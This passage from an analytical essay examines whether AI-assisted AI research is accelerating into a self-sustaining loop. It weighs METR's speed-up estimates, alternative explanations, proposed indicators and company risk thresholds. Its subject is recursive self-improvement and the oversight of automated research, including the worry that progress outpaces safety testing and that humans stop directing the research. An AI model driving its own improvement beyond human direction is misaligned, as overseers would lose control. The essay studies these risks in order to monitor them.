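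If research did pile up in this way, the average over the whole period is a better guide to its pace. On METR's two lines, loss fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year, much less than the recent rate of 0.156. The catch-up explanation also fits the weaker acceleration in Anthropic's loss, which had not plateaued beforehand. It would become less convincing if OpenAI's loss kept falling at the new rate after the backlog ran out. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's next internal model is already a further step below GPT-6.2, although gw's account allows for several successive increases in scale.

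#### Reasoning training

After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic was repeating an earlier change at OpenAI. The 2024 acceleration in the ECI came mainly from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's slope did not change until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, so Anthropic's may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic introduced later than OpenAI.

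The similar size of the two changes supports this explanation. Reasoning training would also help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes all developers, since OpenAI had already sped up during METR's baseline period. But Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, months before its slope changed. METR's staff also had access to internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. They thought other factors contributed in late 2025, so reasoning training could have started the acceleration, with AI labour increasingly sustaining it.

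#### Tuning to benchmarks

Developers work hardest on skills they can measure, and the indices mostly cover those skills. In April, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures. It found strong evidence in three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and its own mathematics index, all of which concentrate on mathematics and programming. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML, followed a single straight line. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools.

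Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, so the WeirdML result may mean that the acceleration is confined to skills developers have trained. It may also mean very little, since Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR is uncertain how scores on well-specified tasks relate to broader ability. OpenAI's loss record is some evidence that tuning does not fully explain recent progress, because predicting unseen code is not a benchmark that post-training can target. But that record comes from a different company and mostly reflects a different part of training.

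#### A one-time jump

Anthropic's Mythos models are a larger class than its Opus models, and moving to a larger model can produce a one-time jump in capability without a lasting change in pace. AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before. A steady pace of 15 points plus a single jump of 14 during the year would have produced the same total.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that this explanation could fit the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because scores kept rising after Mythos. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), another LessWrong comment, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. Two of the results for unreleased models share dates with public models and may come from other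 versions of them, in which case they would add less evidence than results from two separate models. The combination of a jump and a steeper slope seems plausible, and would mean that progress did accelerate, but by less than a factor of 1.9.

### No separate measure of data work

None of these measurements isolates the effect of models labelling data. Better labels, faster training code, a new algorithm and a better choice of experiments could each raise AECI by the same amount. METR's published figures don't divide the acceleration, or AI's share of it, among the stages of training. Even if the 80% is right, it could come entirely from agents that write code and run experiments while people and fixed verifiers still supply the labels.

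Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so better grading of the model's answers can't explain the fall at OpenAI. Better data filtering or synthetic pretraining text could explain it, and models can help with both. But the fall could equally come from larger models or better algorithms. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models on data selected with and without the help of its latest models.

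### A faster pace and a rising pace

If outside improvements are steady, a loop whose gain *r* is below one raises the pace by a fixed factor of 1/(1 − *r*). METR's central figures for Anthropic's pace are 1.9 with AI and about 1.18 without it, a ratio of 1.6. If the pace has settled, *r* is about 0.38, and only about 0.51 at the top of METR's confidence interval, where the pace is 2.8. These values would be too low if recent models had not yet had their full effect.

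If a feedback loop were sustaining itself, the pace of improvement would keep rising. A year at the current pace would add 29 points to AECI, and a year at twice that pace would add 58. Cotra considers continued acceleration a reasonable default, because better models should speed up researchers further, and she notes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But research is getting harder, which raises her estimate of the uplift and also works against compounding. AI labour has to keep increasing just to hold the pace at twice its old level, and has to increase faster to raise it.

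METR's figure of 1.9 comes from comparing the slopes of two straight lines. It is an average over the period since October 2025, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end. Earlier estimates in Anthropic's system cards rose from at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for a later Haiku model. This increase might reflect a rising pace, but the estimates share most of their data, and adding a few strong new models can raise a fitted slope even if the true pace is constant.

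Epoch AI had the same difficulty with a longer record. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and tested how well each predicted later models. Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning predicted best across the three measures where progress had accelerated. But on any one measure, several curves that keep getting steeper did about as well.

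## Signs that the loop is closing or stalling

Published benchmark scores can't show whether the loop is closing, because they fit both a pace of progress that has settled at a higher level and one that is still rising. In 2026, several groups proposed other measures that could tell us more. Most would track how much research AI does. It matters more whether each improvement in the models leads to another of the same size, but that is harder to measure.

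### Proposals for tracking automated research

AISI published its primer on 30 November partly to explain what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. The primer describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI also proposes and tests its own ideas, but people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If agents took over those two jobs, people would have little left to do in the research loop. AISI is also concerned that AI progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and test safeguards, in which case an indicator that takes a year to compile would arrive too late.

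Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a detailed inventory of AI R&D tasks, modelled on O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. O\*NET's own entry for computer research scientists is too vague to be useful, since its first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI instead lists more than sixty tasks in six categories. For example, it separates watching training runs for problems from keeping a large cluster of chips working. It then rates how far AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement).

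The inventory is meant to stop forecasters from extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. A benchmark may test whether an agent can fine-tune a small model, but not whether it can coordinate five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that the list could go out of date. AI researchers might not need to write memos to one another, for example, and future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. Anthropic has already used the rating scale to estimate that Claude leads 26% of its model development work.

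*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, several of which don't require anyone to rate tasks. A company could report how its researchers spend their time, how many it employs, how it divides its computing power, and how much of its research budget goes on equipment instead of staff. Some of this is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. They also want companies to track how well people oversee the research. For instance, if AI made more of the important decisions and its work also contained more defects, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

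Anthropic took a similar approach in September, when it published figures on AI's share of its research, the oversight of its agents and the allocation of its computing power. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. This would be a real improvement, because the public now depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures, as Toner and colleagues point out.

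Toner and colleagues also want more systematic data, but doubt that data alone would settle the dispute, because both sides can cite the same figures as support. Evidence should change people's minds only if the rival views imply different predictions. Suppose someone thinks a self-sustaining loop and a fading one are equally likely. An observation that is 90% likely if the loop is self-sustaining and 85% likely if it is fading raises their confidence in a self-sustaining loop from 50% to just 51%. If the likelihoods are instead 80% and 20%, the observation raises their confidence to 80%. A growing share of AI-written code is closer to the first observation, because both sides expect it.

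### Eight signs

The signs in this table should differ more between a loop that is closing and one that is stalling.

| Sign | Closing | Stalling | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per self-training cycle | Later rounds add as much as earlier ones on new tests | Gains shrink, or scores fall | Academic groups for small models, developers for large ones |
| Performance when human labels are withheld | The loss gets smaller with each generation | The loss stays the same or grows | Developers |
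| Spending on human data | Falls as a share of training costs while models keep improving | Rises in line with training costs | Developers, data companies and auditors |
| Agents' share of the gain of human-tuned models | Passes 100% without help from a stronger model | Levels off, or depends on a stronger model | Independent researchers |
| Progress at fixed compute | Gets faster with the same chips for training and experiments | Stays level or slows without extra chips | Developers, with outside evaluators |
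| Transfer to tasks without a checker | Experts also prefer the new model's work on those tasks | Only scores on checkable tasks rise | Independent evaluators |
| Research uplift from each new model | Each model adds at least as much as the last | Each model adds less | Developers, with outside evaluators |
| Choice of research direction | Projects that agents choose do as well as those that people choose | People still have to make the important choices | Developers and academic groups |

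The first sign is the most direct measure of the data loop, but a gain from one round to the next can come from extra training as well as better labels. To separate the two, a developer could keep the student model fixed and change only the labeller. Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor. Both models label the same pool of data, and the developer trains two copies of one base model, one on each set of labels. If the copy trained on the new model's labels scores 4 points higher than the other, the loop gain from labelling is 4/10, or 0.4. Shafayat and colleagues ran a small version of this test, comparing fixed labels with updated ones, and found no advantage from the updated labels.

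To measure how much people still contribute, a developer would have to retrain the model without any human labels. A model that learns from machine-written answers may still depend on human judgement through a reward model, a rubric or a set of tests. Even a small amount of human data can matter a great deal, as the ratings behind Nemotron-4's reward model did.

Agents have closed about 60% of the gap between small base models and the post-trained versions their developers released. Even reaching 100% would not close the loop while the agents are so much more capable than the models they train. A more informative test would have agents post-train a base model as capable as the one they were built on, without distilling from any stronger model.

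Measuring progress at fixed compute also requires holding constant the compute used for experiments, not just the compute used for training. If a developer trains a model of the same size every six months, the improvement might come from a better recipe found by using more chips for experiments. To control for this, a developer could give two similar research teams the same chips for three months, but give one team the newest model and the other its predecessor. The difference in their results would measure what the newer model adds. METR's pilot with Fable 5 did this for a single eight-hour task. A company might be reluctant to deny a whole team its best model for three months, though the cost would be small compared with its research spending.

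For tasks without a checker, experts would have to compare work from different models without knowing which model produced it. This takes many comparisons because experts often disagree. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a 53% preference for the new model from no improvement. These tasks are still worth testing because the theory of self-training gives the least reason to expect progress on them. If training on mathematics and code reliably improved research plans as well, the shortage of human judgement would matter much less.

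### Signs that lag and signs that mislead

A change in the pace of progress takes time to show up in benchmark scores. Anthropic's capabilities index rose by roughly 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. Ten weeks after such a change, a new model would be less than 3 points above the old trend, which could easily be noise in its score. After six months the gap would be 7 points and easier to see. Outsiders have to wait longer, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. Brinsa notes that METR therefore found it useful to know when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

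Spending on human data also lags, since companies sign contracts before they know how well the next model can label. It also depends on how many models a developer trains. If a developer halves the human labelling per model but trains three times as many models, its spending rises by half even though each model depends less on people. Conversely, a developer could cut its spending because cheap machine labels are good enough for its current products, while its models stop improving. Mercor's rising revenue is therefore weak evidence that the loop is stalling, and a fall would be weak evidence that it is closing.

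Task inventories have a similar problem with their denominators. If agents lead 45 of 60 tasks, their share is 75%. If faster research then creates 20 new tasks that only people can do, the share falls to 56%, even though agents do as much as before. To interpret the fall, researchers would need to know whether the new tasks delay other work. One decision that takes people a month could slow the loop more than 20 reports that no other work depends on.

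Even timing people at work has become unreliable. In a February progress report, METR (2026) pointed out that many developers now run several agents at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task. A developer who used to finish one task an hour might now run four in parallel and finish them all in two hours. Each task takes twice as long, but the developer's output per hour has doubled.

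Tests of agents on training work give earlier signs than broader evidence, which arrives only after the change has happened. But these tests stop being informative when models reach the top score. They also cover only the work that researchers know how to turn into a test, so early signs tend to be narrow.

### Thresholds set by the companies

Developers also need to decide when automated research calls for stronger safeguards. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which came out of an expert workshop, proposed two thresholds and four policy recommendations, with measurable indicators. The leading companies have also written their own thresholds.

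Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI, whether the company has observed the doubling or only expects it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research to be very low, relying partly on a survey of staff. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic objection was that the report overlooked that a large acceleration could come before full automation. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

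Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August with an updated threshold for automated research. The company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, Anthropic was noticeably less sure of its assessment than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic still publicly put the speed-up from AI below twofold.

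The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but also considered it plausible that the true figure had already exceeded two. METR argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

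Both sides were arguing over a difference too small for the evidence to resolve. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to, but Anthropic's threshold compares their progress with what it would have been without AI. METR's central figures imply that progress is 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI, and the top of its confidence interval implies 2.1 times, so Anthropic could be on either side of its threshold.

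On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Basing a threshold partly on expectations leaves time to prepare, but outsiders can't easily check what a company expects. The announcement is some evidence of where Anthropic thinks its research is going, but it adds no new measurement of the loop.

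OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, made AI self-improvement a separate category in April 2025, with two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this could be either an agent that surpasses human research scientists or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, a pace sustained for several months.

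OpenAI calls the first of these signs a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. The lag could be harmful, because progress equal to 15 months at the 2024 pace would take only three months at five times that pace, and it would arrive before anyone could confirm that the speedup had lasted.

A company that announces it has crossed one of these thresholds hasn't shown that its loop sustains itself. If outside improvements are steady, doubling the pace takes a loop gain of 0.5, and a fivefold increase takes 0.8. Both are below one, so progress would settle at the faster pace instead of accelerating without limit. The thresholds are reasonable for deciding on safeguards, though, because a fivefold pace could overwhelm safety testing even if it rose no further.

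### Forecasts and the reasons behind them

In 2024, David Owen interviewed AI researchers for Epoch AI, and they thought AI was most likely to speed up coding and debugging, which proved right. Researchers whom Forethought interviewed the same year gave estimates ranging from a 2-fold to a 20-fold acceleration if AI labour became abundant, and the evidence since then has not ruled out either end of that range.

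A June preprint by Lermen (2026) describes a later study by Field and colleagues, who interviewed 25 leading researchers from industry and academia in 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about when it would happen. At least one expected AI to make non-trivial contributions within one to two years. If OpenAI's researchers are right that Codex helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, that forecast has come true.

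METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction on other subjects) to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. They then estimated the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. At that speed, a leap like the one from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 would happen every year.

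Eighteen people are too few to put much weight on their average, but asking the question conditionally is an advance. Suppose two forecasters each see a 15% chance that AI will match top researchers and that this will lead to a threefold acceleration. One thinks parity is 50% likely and would lead to the acceleration 30% of the time. The other thinks parity is only 20% likely but would lead to the acceleration 75% of the time. Their overall estimates match, but if parity arrived, the first would raise the estimate to 30% and the second to 75%. The first sees bottlenecks in research as the larger obstacle, while the second has more doubt that AI will become capable enough.

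Company leaders have made bolder predictions about when AI research will be automated. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it has reached the first goal. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, also expects a fully automated, multi-agent research system by 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, as saying in 2025 that an automated researcher was "a few years away".

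These dates are close together, but they are for different events. OpenAI could meet its goal of an automated researcher while people still chose the company's research priorities, and Clark's prediction would then not have come true. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is similarly hard to judge. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the term might cover a range of abilities, and that the prediction might refer to the start of that range or to a system well inside it. Anthropic describes the system as working at 10 to 100 times human speed, like a country of geniuses in a data centre. A forecaster could claim success on the weaker reading even if people still had to direct the research.

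Company leaders can see unreleased models, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they also use rapid progress to raise money and recruit staff, and Lermen advises reading their statements with that in mind. Academic and independent forecasters have fewer such incentives but know less about what happens inside the companies.

Most forecasts of early dates extend a trend. Epoch AI gives two well-known examples: *Situational Awareness* extended the growth of effective compute to a level its author judged sufficient for an automated researcher, and *AI 2027* extended the length of tasks that models can complete. This method has worked better than many people expected. Those who predict later dates usually accept the trends but doubt that they measure everything a researcher does. Agents still do badly at open-ended research, experiments need scarce chips, and faster research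 may keep creating work for people.

OpenAI's own records can support either view. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. If the odds of success keep growing by the same factor every seven months, the share will reach about 92% by March 2028. The company would have something close to an automated researcher for tasks that take a day or less. But a project that requires ten such tasks in a row would succeed without help only about 45% of the time, if failures were independent and agents could not recover from them. Whether OpenAI meets its target may therefore depend less on how often agents fail than on whether they notice and repair their failures.
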